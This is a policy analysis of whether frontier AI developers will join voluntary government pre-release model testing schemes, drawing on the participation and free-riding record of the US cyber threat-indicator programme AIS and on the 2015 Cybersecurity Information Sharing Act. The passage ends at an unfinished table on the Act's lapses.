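# Will frontier AI developers take part in voluntary government model access schemes? Evidence from US cyber information sharing

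## The two kinds of voluntary scheme

In a voluntary model access scheme, a frontier developer lets government testers use a new AI model before its release, although no law requires it to. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest level of capability. Britain and the United States both run such schemes. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before passing them to other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies no authority to require a licence or clearance before a release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the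 firm Skadden, found no penalty for a developer that declines, although they thought it might lose ground in bidding for government contracts.

Developers can refuse a government request for access, so a voluntary scheme depends on whether they agree to give it and then do what they agreed. The first US agreements date from August 2024, so the AI record alone is too short to show whether developers will do either. The US has a longer record of voluntary schemes in cyber security. Since 2016 the federal government has invited companies to send it technical details of attacks on their networks, so that other organisations can defend themselves, and companies have been free to ignore the invitation.

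### What testers do with a model

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year. The quickest method is automated. Software asks the model a long set of questions, and another model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. In agent tests, the testers give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a string of text hidden in a target computer, and see whether it succeeds. Specialists also work with the model by hand, for instance by asking for help with each step of a particular crime. The slowest method is a trial in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others use ordinary tools such as internet search, and the testers compare how well they do.

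The institute planned to run these tests in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. A worrying result would trigger another week or two of manual work, and a large jump in capability could require several weeks. These estimates are old, and models can now work alone for far longer than they could then. That probably makes a thorough test slower, though testers can also automate more of it.

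Testers then tell the developer what they found. In OpenAI's own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers reported weaknesses in the company's safeguards, its engineers fixed them, and the testing began again.

What a tester can learn depends on the access the developer gives. In the simplest arrangement, the tester types requests into an interface and reads the replies, much as a customer would. This exposes little of the developer's intellectual property, but it makes refusals hard to interpret. If the model refuses to explain how to break into a power company's network, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or was trained to refuse.

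A version with reduced safeguards removes much of that doubt. The developer switches off the filters around the model, or supplies a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes this as "black-box" access, the same as ordinary interface use, because the tester still sees only the model's outputs. But a helpful-only version is much more useful for judging danger, because it gives an idea of what a criminal could get from the model after finding a way around its safeguards. It is also riskier to share, because a dishonest tester could use it to help with a real attack.

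The deepest kind of access is to the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. A tester with "white-box" access can watch and alter the model's internal activity, which sometimes reveals abilities that questioning alone would miss. Charnock and colleagues rate this access as the most accurate basis for a test and the largest security risk. Developers can provide it without handing over a copy of the weights. Testers can work through a restricted connection to the developer's servers or come to its offices.

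"Grey-box" access gives a tester more than the interface but less than the weights. The tester might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or retrain the model on data they choose. Researchers have used even the probabilities to work out hidden details of a model's size and architecture.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels and reports no consensus on the minimum access a proper test needs. The paper is about private evaluators rather than governments, and Google supported the work. But the lack of an agreed minimum matters just as much for a government agreement, because a developer can keep a promise of "access" by providing only an interface for a few days.

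### How a threat indicator travels

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the main cyber programme in this comparison, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which started in 2016. Participants share cyber threat indicators, which are pieces of technical information that identify an attack or a weakness, such as a malicious internet address or the sender's address on a fraudulent email. AIS is free, but joining takes some work. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)* lists the steps: a company agrees to terms of use, installs software that works with the system's technical standards, obtains a digital certificate (for which it may have to pay) and signs an agreement to connect its machines to CISA's.

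Suppose a bank has done all this, and its security staff see a computer at an unfamiliar internet address trying stolen passwords on the bank's login page. They block the address, put it into a standard machine-readable record and send the record to CISA. Analysts review it and remove personal information unrelated to the threat, according to *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), a report by the inspector general's office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG). CISA then sends the record to the other members, leaving out the bank's name unless the bank has consented, according to CISA's *How Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Works*. A hospital receives the record and blocks the address before the attacker tries the hospital's systems. The hospital could also have ignored the record, because members decide for themselves what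 to do with the information.

Sending the record did little for the bank, which had already blocked the address. The bank gains when it receives records from other members. In these programmes, a member is an organisation connected to the system, and a contributor is a member that also sends information to it. The hospital receives the bank's record whether or not it has ever sent one of its own. If it never sends one, it is free-riding, which means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing anything itself.

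CISA's *AIS Fact Sheet* (2023) invites organisations to join "both to receive and share". But most of what AIS distributes comes from government agencies, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). DHS OIG partly blamed the programme's weak results on the limited number of members that shared anything.

### CISA, CAISI and the 2015 Act

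CISA is the agency in the Department of Homeland Security that runs AIS. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February 2025.

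The 2015 Act is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some kinds of legal liability when they share cyber threat information. It has the same initials as the agency CISA, whose website calls the law "CISA 2015". DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap from Congress keeps the protections in force only until 11 December 2026.

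The two agencies' work now overlaps as well. Under the June 2026 order, CISA helps to design the framework for early government access to AI models, alongside the Treasury and the National Security Agency, and NIST has a consulting role. CISA brings to this work ten years' experience of asking companies for cyber threat data.

### Signing, delivery and depth

Participation in a voluntary scheme can be measured in three ways: whether developers agree to give access (signing), whether they give it for a particular release (delivery), and whether they give enough time and access for a useful test (depth). A scheme can do well on one measure and badly on the others. Each measure has a rough equivalent in cyber information sharing.

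| Measure | Model access | Cyber information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing | A developer agrees to give testers access | A company becomes a member |
| Delivery | Testers get a particular model before its release | A member sends in indicators |
| Depth | Testers have the time and the kind of access that a useful test needs | The indicators carry enough context for others to act on |

Rates of signing, delivery and depth can differ widely. Suppose there are six developers and all of them sign. Over the next year they release 20 models, and government testers get access to eight before release. For six of the eight, testers get access through an interface six days before release, with every safeguard switched on. For the other two, they have a helpful-only version for a month. Signing is then 100%, delivery is 40% (eight of 20), and depth is 25% (two of eight). Only 10% of releases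 (two of 20) have had a useful test, yet a minister could truthfully announce that every leading developer had joined. A scheme with two signatories, each giving a month's deep access to every model it released, might well find more problems.

Signing is also the easiest of the three to observe from outside, which tends to make a scheme look better than it is. Agencies announce agreements in press releases but disclose less about the terms. NIST would not release its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The White House settled the details of its voluntary cyber tests in August 2026 but had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

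The main public figure on delivery is the total number of evaluations CAISI has completed, which was more than 40 by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total isn't split into tests before and after release, and there is no count of the models that developers could have submitted, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. On depth, NIST's announcement says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but gives no figures.

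Developers' own documents occasionally provide firmer evidence. Charnock and colleagues used them to establish that UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. By UK AISI's own early estimates, less than a week is enough for the automated tests but little else, so the model counts fully towards delivery but scores poorly on depth.

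### Why compare them

Cyber information sharing resembles model access in the ways that should drive a company's decision to take part. Both are voluntary and involve a company sharing private information that could hurt it in the wrong hands. A bank that reports an attack may reveal how well its defences held, and a developer that gives the government access to its model exposes what Hurel and colleagues count among the most sensitive intellectual property in the technology industry.

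Both kinds of scheme also mostly benefit people other than the company taking part. If testers discover that a model can plan a serious cyberattack, this mainly helps the people who would have been attacked, while the developer gives up staff time and perhaps delays a launch. The developer does benefit from finding flaws early and from goodwill in the government. But a rival that submits nothing may also benefit from some of the resulting public confidence in AI products, much as the hospital benefits from the bank's warning. Companies tend to do less of this kind of work than everyone would like, and the history of AIS gives some idea of how large the shortfall can be.

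The most obvious weakness of the comparison is that AIS has had hundreds of members, while there are only about six frontier developers. Five companies had signed with CAISI by May 2026. Three were in NIST's announcement, and the other two were Anthropic and OpenAI, whose earlier agreements CAISI had renegotiated, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. If one developer changes its mind, the participation rate moves by about 17 percentage points, and an average across hundreds of banks, utilities and software firms doesn't help predict which one will.

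Officials can also deal with six companies in person. In August 2026 the White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the new tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CISA could not put that kind of personal pressure on every AIS member that shared nothing. The AIS record is therefore likely to be a poor guide to how many developers will sign. It may be a better guide to what they do after signing, when the public can see much less.

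## How many members of the cyber programme contributed, and why most did not

Hardly any members of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) have contributed to it. In 2018, nine of its 252 members did. The programme grew to 304 members in 2020, then lost half of them in one year.

The inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security has reviewed AIS five times since 2017, because the 2015 Act called for regular reports to Congress. Its reviews supply nearly all the public figures on participation. They are patchy, but they suggest that members' reasons for not contributing were different from the reasons so many of them left.

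### Members and contributors, 2016 to 2024

The membership figures below and the indicator totals from 2017 onwards come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The 2016 indicator total and the contributor counts come from the office's 2020 review, which covered 2017 and 2018.

| Year | Federal members | Non-federal members | All members | Contributors | Indicators shared (millions) |
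| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | – | 0.2 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 9 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | – | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | – | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | – | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | – | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | – | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | – | 10.3 |

About 1% of members contributed in 2017 and just under 4% in 2018. In November 2017 the department adopted a plan to recruit members, and it ran quarterly online seminars about the programme. Over the following year AIS gained 64 members but only seven contributors, which in the terms used for model access is a large increase in signing and a very small one in delivery.

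Non-federal members include state and local governments, foreign partners and industry information-sharing centres, as well as companies. Some contributors were parts of the federal government. For 2023 and 2024, CISA officials named four that sent information to AIS members: the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy, the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, and Customs and Border Protection. The published counts for 2017 and 2018 don't separate companies from agencies, so the rate for companies alone could be even lower.

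Federal agencies were less free to stay out than companies were. In October 2015 the White House budget office told them to work with Homeland Security on an automated sharing system within 12 months. In a January 2016 memorandum, the White House then told agencies to take an active part in AIS and find the resources for it. But federal membership fell by about 65% between 2020 and 2024, almost exactly as much as non-federal membership. Some of the agencies that left probably still receive the data through a shared service that CISA runs for them. Still, nobody enforced the instructions, and they do not seem to have made agencies any more likely to stay than non-federal members, which were only invited to join.

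### One agency and one company

The indicator totals swing far more than membership does, and two contributors account for most of the swings.

AIS sends out its indicators in separate collections. The public collection goes to every member, the federal collection goes to government agencies, and a much smaller one goes to organisations that have signed a closer agreement with CISA. In 2022 a federal agency that had been supplying around nine million indicators stopped contributing, and the federal collection shrank from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The inspector general did not name the agency. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* explained that the agency left because of unspecified security concerns about moving information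 from its own system into AIS. CISA did not answer questions about the matter.

If we subtract the federal collection from each year's total, we get the number of indicators in the collections open to companies and other outsiders. It was about 404,000 in 2021 and 396,000 in 2022. The comparable figure for 2018 was 408,000. Over those four years non-federal membership fell from 219 to 117, and the supply of indicators to non-federal members stayed almost level. The simplest explanation is that the members who left had been sending next to nothing. (New government data might have happened to fill a gap they left, but it would have had to match it closely.)

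The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided. A cyber security platform joined in March of that year and began to pass on indicators as its own customers reported them. It added more than four million indicators to the public collection (89% of the total) and more than four million to the federal one (83%). Without it, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.5 million, an increase of about 40% on 2023 rather than a tenfold one.

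The DHS Office of Inspector General warned in 2025 that CISA was relying too heavily on this one company. The contributing agency's departure in 2022 had already shown the danger of relying on one member. The total can also mislead as a measure of success, because one contributor can increase the volume tenfold while more than a hundred other members share no more than before.

### The arithmetic of free-riding

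The obvious explanation for so few contributors is free-riding. An invented case shows why it is hard to avoid.

Suppose 250 organisations belong to a programme. Sending one good indicator costs the sender $5,000, mostly in staff time to confirm the attack, remove private details and format the record. The indicator is worth $100 to each member, including the sender. The members together gain $25,000, far more than the cost, but the sender gets only $100 of that and so loses $4,900.

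If all 250 members contribute one indicator each, every member pays $5,000 and receives 250 indicators worth $25,000, for a profit of $20,000. A member that holds back while the others contribute still receives 249 indicators, worth $24,900, and pays nothing. Holding back leaves it better off however many others contribute. Every member faces the same choice, so if each follows its own interest, nobody contributes and nobody gains anything.

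In general, if a contribution costs *c* and is worth *b* to each of *n* members, it benefits the group whenever *nb* is greater than *c*, but benefits the sender only when *b* alone is greater than *c*. In the invented case, any contribution that costs between $100 and $25,000 benefits the group but not the sender.

Recruiting more members raises *n*, which makes each contribution more valuable to the group but not to the sender. This fits what happened between 2017 and 2018. Reducing the burden on the sender, however, can increase contributions. The security platform that joined in 2024 already collected indicators from its customers as part of its business, so passing one more to CISA probably took almost no extra effort. Its reasons for joining are not public, but it is the kind of contributor we would expect from the arithmetic.

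The case also shows when a failure to contribute is not a worrying form of free-riding. Suppose the same indicator arrives late and without explanation, so it is worth only $10 to each member. Sharing it would then cost $5,000 and bring the group only $2,500, so the sender is right to keep it. A count of contributors therefore cannot show whether members are withholding valuable information or have little worth sending.

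### What economists predicted

Economists had analysed versions of this problem well before AIS existed. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. More spending lowers a firm's chance of a breach. When the firms share information, each also gets some of the benefit of the other's spending.

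They found that sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security more cheaply, which benefits both firms and society. Each firm also spends less on its own security, and its protection can rise or fall depending on how spending translates into safety. But unless something rewards sharing or penalises refusal, each firm will try to take the other's information and give none back.

A simple example shows why a firm might be tempted to cheat. Suppose each of two firms would spend $100,000 on security if it were alone, and sharing gives each firm half the benefit of the other's spending. If both share, each can spend about $67,000 and be as safe as before, since $67,000 plus half of $67,000 is about $100,000. If one firm secretly stops sharing, its partner receives nothing and goes back to spending $100,000. The firm that cheated still gets half the benefit of that spending, so it needs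 to spend only $50,000. It saves about $17,000 by cheating, even though sharing took no staff time and carried no legal risk.

Part of this temptation depends on the partner noticing and spending more. That is plausible between two firms, or perhaps among half a dozen, but one member among 250 would make little difference. AIS members therefore had only the simpler motive from the invented case.

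Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). They model two firms that sell competing products to customers who prefer better security. The firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing carries a risk, because leaked news of a breach can drive customers away. In this model, a firm that invests more in security has more reason to share information, and vice versa. Sharing is worth more to larger firms and where products are close substitutes.

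The two models disagree about whether sharing makes firms spend less on security. They differ because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that better security can win customers. AIS offered little of that reward. Its members came from many industries, so many of them, such as banks and hospitals, didn't compete for the same customers. CISA also normally withholds contributors' names, so they get no credit from customers. The pessimistic model therefore seems to fit AIS better.

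Neither model explains why members would leave, yet the number of non-federal members fell by 165 between 2020 and 2024. If most AIS members had been free-riding on a useful service, membership should have stayed high with the contribution rate close to zero. Many of those who left must have decided that receiving the data wasn't worth the trouble, or left for reasons that had little to do with the data.

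### Poor data

There is good evidence that the data disappointed members. For its 2020 review, DHS OIG asked 17 members about the quality of the indicators AIS sent them. Eleven said the indicators lacked the context needed to decide what to do about a threat, and six had to buy or find extra information elsewhere before they could use them. Companies were less satisfied than federal agencies. Six of the seven companies complained about missing context, compared with five of the ten agencies, and only one of the five members that described the programme as effective or helpful was a company.

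An internet address is a poor basis for action unless the member knows what kind of attack came from it and how long ago. The address might belong to a hosting company that also serves thousands of harmless websites, or the attacker might have abandoned it months earlier. Customers may then lose access for no reason if the member blocks it. Investigating an address first takes an analyst part of a morning, and there were millions of indicators.

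Some indicators were wrong. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) describes false alarms from indicators that contributors had not confirmed, and entries in the public collection that were known, harmless addresses. CISA responded by improving the list of safe addresses that it filters out. False alarms cost recipients money, so a feed with enough of them leaves a member worse off if it lacks the staff to sort through them.

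CISA officials told the inspectors that the volume of indicators troubled members less than the difficulty of picking out those that applied to their own industry. Some security equipment can hold only a limited number of indicators, so its owner has to choose among them. Some members ignored uncategorised data and used feeds designed for their sector instead. The Treasury's security operations centre reported getting information from CISA several weeks or months after the attackers had been active, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025).

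Poor data explains the departures better than free-riding does, but the two are connected. DHS OIG considered the small number of contributors the main obstacle to better indicators. A programme with few contributors has little first-hand information about attacks, and members who find it unhelpful have less reason to contribute. Free-riding can start this cycle. Once the data is poor enough, the cycle continues even among members who would willingly have contributed to a better programme.

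CISA tried to improve the programme by launching AIS 2.0 in March 2022. The launch had been due in December 2018, but CISA had to wait for an industry body to finish the technical standards. The new version had more room for context and gave each indicator a score so members could filter out the doubtful ones. It also let contributors use a single portal, track what they had submitted and stay anonymous.

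If bad data and clumsy technology had been the only problems, membership should have recovered after the upgrade. It fell from 135 in 2022 to 88 in 2023, then rose to 105. This is weak evidence, because CISA stopped promoting AIS only two months after launching the new version. Some members may also have dropped off because they hadn't moved to the new version when CISA shut down the old one in May 2023. Still, there is no sign that members who had left came back because of the upgrade. Without the security platform, the upgrade would also have had little visible effect on contributions.

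### The work and the risk of contributing

Some members had useful information but no practical way to send it. A small company might write up an attack in an email, but the DHS Office of Inspector General found in 2022 that smaller companies and agencies lacked the staff and tools to convert such a report to the standard that AIS uses. Commercial security products could have helped more, but many still handled the standard inconsistently in 2024, eight years after the programme began.

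Even larger members had difficulties. For the 2020 review, the inspectors asked 14 members about CISA's support. Three reported technical problems such as incompatible file formats, and another three wanted training in how to use the indicators they received and send information back. One said a company had to upgrade its system before it could receive the data properly.

A small hospital that receives indicators but cannot format its own is free-riding by the definition used here, although it isn't holding back for advantage. This matters for designing a scheme, because a reward for contributing would be wasted on an organisation that can't contribute, whereas a tool that does the formatting might be enough to let it do so. The published evidence does not show how many AIS members were in that position. Some federal agencies told CISA that they had nothing original to offer the wider community,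 and many companies could presumably have said the same.

Other members could contribute but were afraid to. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General lists several fears that the Justice Department identified among companies in 2023 and 2024. Some companies believed that cooperating with law enforcement would bring trouble from regulators or harm their business. Some worried that sharing could disrupt their current operations or raise antitrust problems. The legal protections in the 2015 Act were supposed to address many of these fears, but companies still had them eight years later.

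In September 2026, the FBI's cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, complained that companies still shared too little information. He thought they misunderstood what the bureau did with it (Starks, 2026, *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*). Leatherman was describing other people's motives, and he wants more information from them, but his view agrees with what the Justice Department had reported earlier.

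Federal agencies, which had no competitors to worry about, were also reluctant. Some would share with other agencies but not through the public collection. Others were willing to share with American companies but uneasy that foreign members would see the same data. Some did not want to spend staff time preparing information for outsiders. Their behaviour suggests that profit only partly explains free-riding, since an agency, like a company, gains little from warning strangers and must fund the work from its own budget.

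In the terms of the invented case, all these problems raise the cost of contributing, which makes free-riding more likely. No inspector has tried to estimate what an indicator costs to send or what it is worth to the organisation that receives it. The model can therefore show that free-riding was likely, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the failure to contribute was due to free-riding.

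### Too few staff, and the halving of 2021

CISA put very little effort into finding members or keeping them. In 2017 and 2018 nobody worked on AIS full time. The programme manager spent half of her working time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. In August 2021 the programme lost two contractor posts when their funding ran out.

In May 2022 CISA stopped promoting AIS. The inspector general, whose September 2024 report covered 2021 and 2022, could not explain why, because senior CISA executives never agreed to an interview despite repeated requests. The Record reported that at least one major organisation had not known AIS existed until it did its own research and contacted CISA. The agency had also planned an online marketplace to attract contributors, but reorganised its offices and never opened it. According to FedScoop, managers also stopped work on a guide to promoting the programme,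 partly because they had inaccurate information about its members.

The 2024 review attributed the fall in membership between 2020 and 2022 partly to the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep contributors. That is a reasonable criticism of CISA, but it does not explain the timing well. Almost all of the fall came in 2021, when membership went from 304 to 150, and CISA did not pause its outreach until May 2022. The fall also did not follow the loss of an earlier strategy for keeping members. The programme had no dedicated staff in 2017 and 2018 either, yet it grew quickly.

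Neither The Record nor FedScoop gives a separate cause for the drop in 2021. Many members may have stopped using the system earlier, with CISA only removing them from its count that year. CISA's poor records make this plausible, and it would explain why so many appeared to leave at once. Some agencies may also have moved to a shared connection and stopped counting as members, but this could explain only part of the drop, since 123 of the 154 lost members were non-federal. Both explanations are guesses, so a forecaster should probably treat the halving as unexplained, not as 154 separate decisions to leave.

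Weak outreach helps to explain why CISA failed to replace the members it lost. In September 2024 the agency began work on a new recruitment strategy as part of a larger project, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services. CISA's *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* describes a plan to bring the agency's threat-information services together on one platform, alongside a modernised AIS. A year later CISA's leaders had not approved an outline of what would happen to AIS if the 2015 Act lapsed. Officials put the average cost of running AIS at $1 million a month. That is about $114,000 a year for each of the 105 members in 2024, although organisations that get the data indirectly also benefit.

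### How far the figures can be trusted

The number of members is an imperfect guide to how many organisations use the data, because CISA's indicators also reach people through commercial security products, industry sharing centres and companies that combine data from many sources. For example, the Treasury's operations centre chose not to use AIS directly and took the indicators from one of those companies, AlienVault, so the membership figures don't include it. The number of organisations using the data may therefore have fallen by less than 65% after 2020, and might not have fallen at all.

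Contributors are hard to count for the same reason. The platform that joined in 2024 is one contributor in the official figures, but its indicators come from its customers, of whom there may be a great many. A sharing centre could also pass on reports from dozens of companies under a single membership. The rates of 1% and 4% describe direct contributions, so the share of organisations whose information reached AIS could have been higher. These rates are also eight years old. The 2025 review counts members and indicators but gives no new figure for contributors, even though the inspector general had described their scarcity as the programme's main weakness.

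The indicator totals are less reliable than the membership figures. The DHS Office of Inspector General was satisfied that membership had grown, but it could not verify CISA's report that indicator sharing had risen by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020. In 2018, CISA had lost the software that produced such reports because it lacked the staff to run it. Its staff had no direct access to the databases, so they had to ask a contractor for the totals. They also showed the inspectors two diagrams of the system in which the data went to different places.

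Totals for other years have problems too, because they count an indicator twice if it appears in both the public and the federal collection. The number of different indicators in 2024 was probably nearer five million than ten million. Some totals are also less exact than they look. The 2025 review gives 1,732,389 for 2017, which is exactly the sum of two figures in the earlier review: 332,389 indicators from private organisations and a rounded 1.4 million from federal ones. These errors are too small to hide a collapse like that of 2022, but they make changes of 10 or 20% too unreliable to base a forecast on.

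The evidence on members' opinions of the programme is the weakest of all. For the 2025 review, the inspectors asked 135 members for their views, 25 federal and 110 non-federal. Only ten replied, all private organisations, and those the inspectors interviewed said that AIS was useful and helped to protect their systems. Companies were much less positive in the 2020 review, and the 2022 upgrade may explain some of the difference. But organisations that like a service are also more likely to remain members and to answer questions about it, and there is no published survey of those that left.

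## What legal protection did for participation

The 2015 Act removed much of the legal risk of sharing cyber threat information, yet few AIS members contributed. When the Act expired for six weeks in 2025, sharing seems to have slowed rather than stopped, though no reliable measurements exist from that period. The evidence suggests that legal protection helps companies that already want to share but does little to persuade others.

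### Before 2015

Before 2015, if a bank spotted someone trying stolen passwords from an unfamiliar IP address, its lawyers could have found several reasons not to tell anyone. The address might belong to a customer, who could sue over the disclosure. Regularly sharing such information with other banks might look like collusion. If the bank gave the record to the government, a journalist might obtain it through a public records request, or a regulator might treat it as evidence of poor security.

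Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, named some of the laws behind these worries in CyberScoop's *Here’s what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month*. They include antitrust law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking) and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what communications companies can disclose about their customers. Daniel was warning about what would happen if the 2015 Act expired, but companies faced the same laws before Congress passed it.

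It is hard to say how many companies did not share information for these reasons. IT-ISAC's *A Decade of CISA 2015* (2025), a review by the technology industry's information-sharing centre, says "real or perceived" risks kept many companies from taking part, but gives no number. The centre's own members were already sharing before the Act. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had also said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. But IT-ISAC points out that cautious company lawyers often prefer a statute to a regulator's policy statement.

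Companies also lacked a convenient way to share information. Analysts were still copying indicators by hand from spreadsheets into their security tools. The Act introduced legal protection and an automated sharing system together, so it is difficult to tell how much each affected participation.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 had already dealt with some of the fears. It covers security information about systems such as power grids when a company voluntarily gives that information to the Department of Homeland Security and attaches a statement asking for protection. The law exempts the information from public records requests and stops the government and private litigants from using it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. It does not protect warnings that one company sends directly to another.

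Congress passed the 2015 Act 13 years after the 2002 law. According to the Congressional Research Service, it acted because the government still did not know the extent of the cyber threats facing the country. Confidentiality alone had apparently not brought in enough information. This evidence is indirect, however, and does not show how many companies used the earlier law.

### The five protections

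The 2015 Act protects companies that share two kinds of information: cyber threat indicators and "defensive measures", such as a rule for what a firewall should block. It does not mention artificial intelligence, but that does not settle whether its protections could cover access to an AI model.

**Immunity from lawsuits.** Suppose the internet address in the bank's record belongs to a customer whose computer the attacker took over, and the customer sues the bank for sharing personal data. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), the court must promptly dismiss the case if the bank followed the Act's rules, which required it to share the record for a cybersecurity purpose, remove personal information not directly related to the threat and guard the record against unauthorised access. The Act authorises such sharing even where another federal, state or local law would forbid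 it. This authorisation has become more valuable because 22 states have passed broad privacy laws since the Act took effect, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and those laws can treat an internet address as personal data.

Immunity also depends on how a company shares. According to Workplace Privacy Report's (2016) summary of government guidance, companies get immunity if they share through AIS, a government web form, email to the Department of Homeland Security or an industry sharing centre. A bank that sends its record straight to the FBI generally doesn't get immunity, although it keeps some of the other protections. The immunity covers only the sharing, so customers can still sue the bank if its poor security let the attacker empty their accounts. A US statute also doesn't protect a multinational company from foreign privacy law.

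Under the antitrust exemption, two banks can exchange threat information or help each other deal with an attack without breaking antitrust law, as long as they do so for a cybersecurity purpose. The exemption no longer applies if the conversation turns to prices, customer lists or plans for new products.

Federal and state agencies must withhold a bank's record of a cyber attack from anyone who requests it under freedom of information laws. This exemption addresses the fear that a journalist, competitor or customer's lawyer will learn about the attack through such a request. It can't prevent a leak, and the bank must still follow any other law that requires it to disclose a breach.

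**Privilege and trade secrets.** After a serious attack, a company's lawyers often direct the investigation so that its findings stay confidential under attorney-client privilege. The company can lose this privilege by showing the findings to an outsider. Under the Act, giving indicators or defensive measures to the federal government does not waive the privilege or any trade secret protection. The company can also label the information as its own commercial property. These provisions apply to information given to the federal government, so a company has less assurance when sharing it with a rival.

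**Limits on regulators.** Federal, state and local authorities may not use what the bank shared to regulate its lawful activities or to bring an enforcement action over them. They may use shared information when writing cyber security rules, and a regulator that finds the same weakness in its own inspection may act on it. The government can also use shared information to investigate certain crimes, including fraud and identity theft, so a company that worries about attracting law enforcement's attention still has some grounds for concern.

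### Why protection was not enough

These protections were in force from December 2015 until 30 September 2025. In that time, few AIS members contributed, and membership grew and then shrank. The protections stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain both the growth and the decline. They also weren't enough to get most members to contribute.

Free-riding may explain why. In the earlier invented case, sending an indicator cost a member $5,000 and brought it a benefit of $100. If legal risk had added $2,000 to the cost, the Act would have removed that $2,000, but the member would still have lost $4,900 by contributing.

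Protection matters much more to a company that is close to breaking even on sharing. A security firm that sends indicators automatically might spend $50 on each and get $100 of benefit. If, without protection, a lawyer had to review each one at a cost of $200, the firm would stop. We should therefore expect legal protection to make the most difference to companies that already find sharing cheap and worthwhile. These companies may be few, but they can supply a large share of the indicators.

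Companies also have to trust the protection, and the fears that the Justice Department identified in 2023 and 2024 suggest that some did not. They may have misunderstood the law, or they may have correctly recognized risks that it did not cover.

The Act also protects companies that share with one another, so AIS alone is not a complete test of it. IT-ISAC concedes that few companies send indicators directly through AIS, but says sharing has grown substantially elsewhere. In one of its examples, a member discovered an attack on a previously unknown flaw in another company's product. The member told the manufacturer and warned the other members, who could protect themselves two weeks before the manufacturer released a fix. In another example, a food company noticed suspicious bank transfers and told others in its industry, which led to the discovery of a fraud affecting several sectors.

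Companies might have been slower to do this without the antitrust exemption. But the centre depends on such sharing and was campaigning for the Act's renewal, and it gives no count of exchanges before and after 2015. *Cybersecurity* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also found that policies and actions under the Act had contributed to sharing between the government and others. The report relied largely on agencies' reports of what they had done, and did not estimate how much sharing would have happened without the Act.

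### What happened when the Act lapsed

The best evidence on whether protection was necessary should come from the periods when it had lapsed. The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, just as a spending dispute shut down much of the federal government. Congress revived the Act on 12 November, let it lapse again at the end of January and renewed it on 3 February 2026. A later stopgap bill moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

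| Period | The 2015 Act | Approximate length |
| --- | --- | --- |
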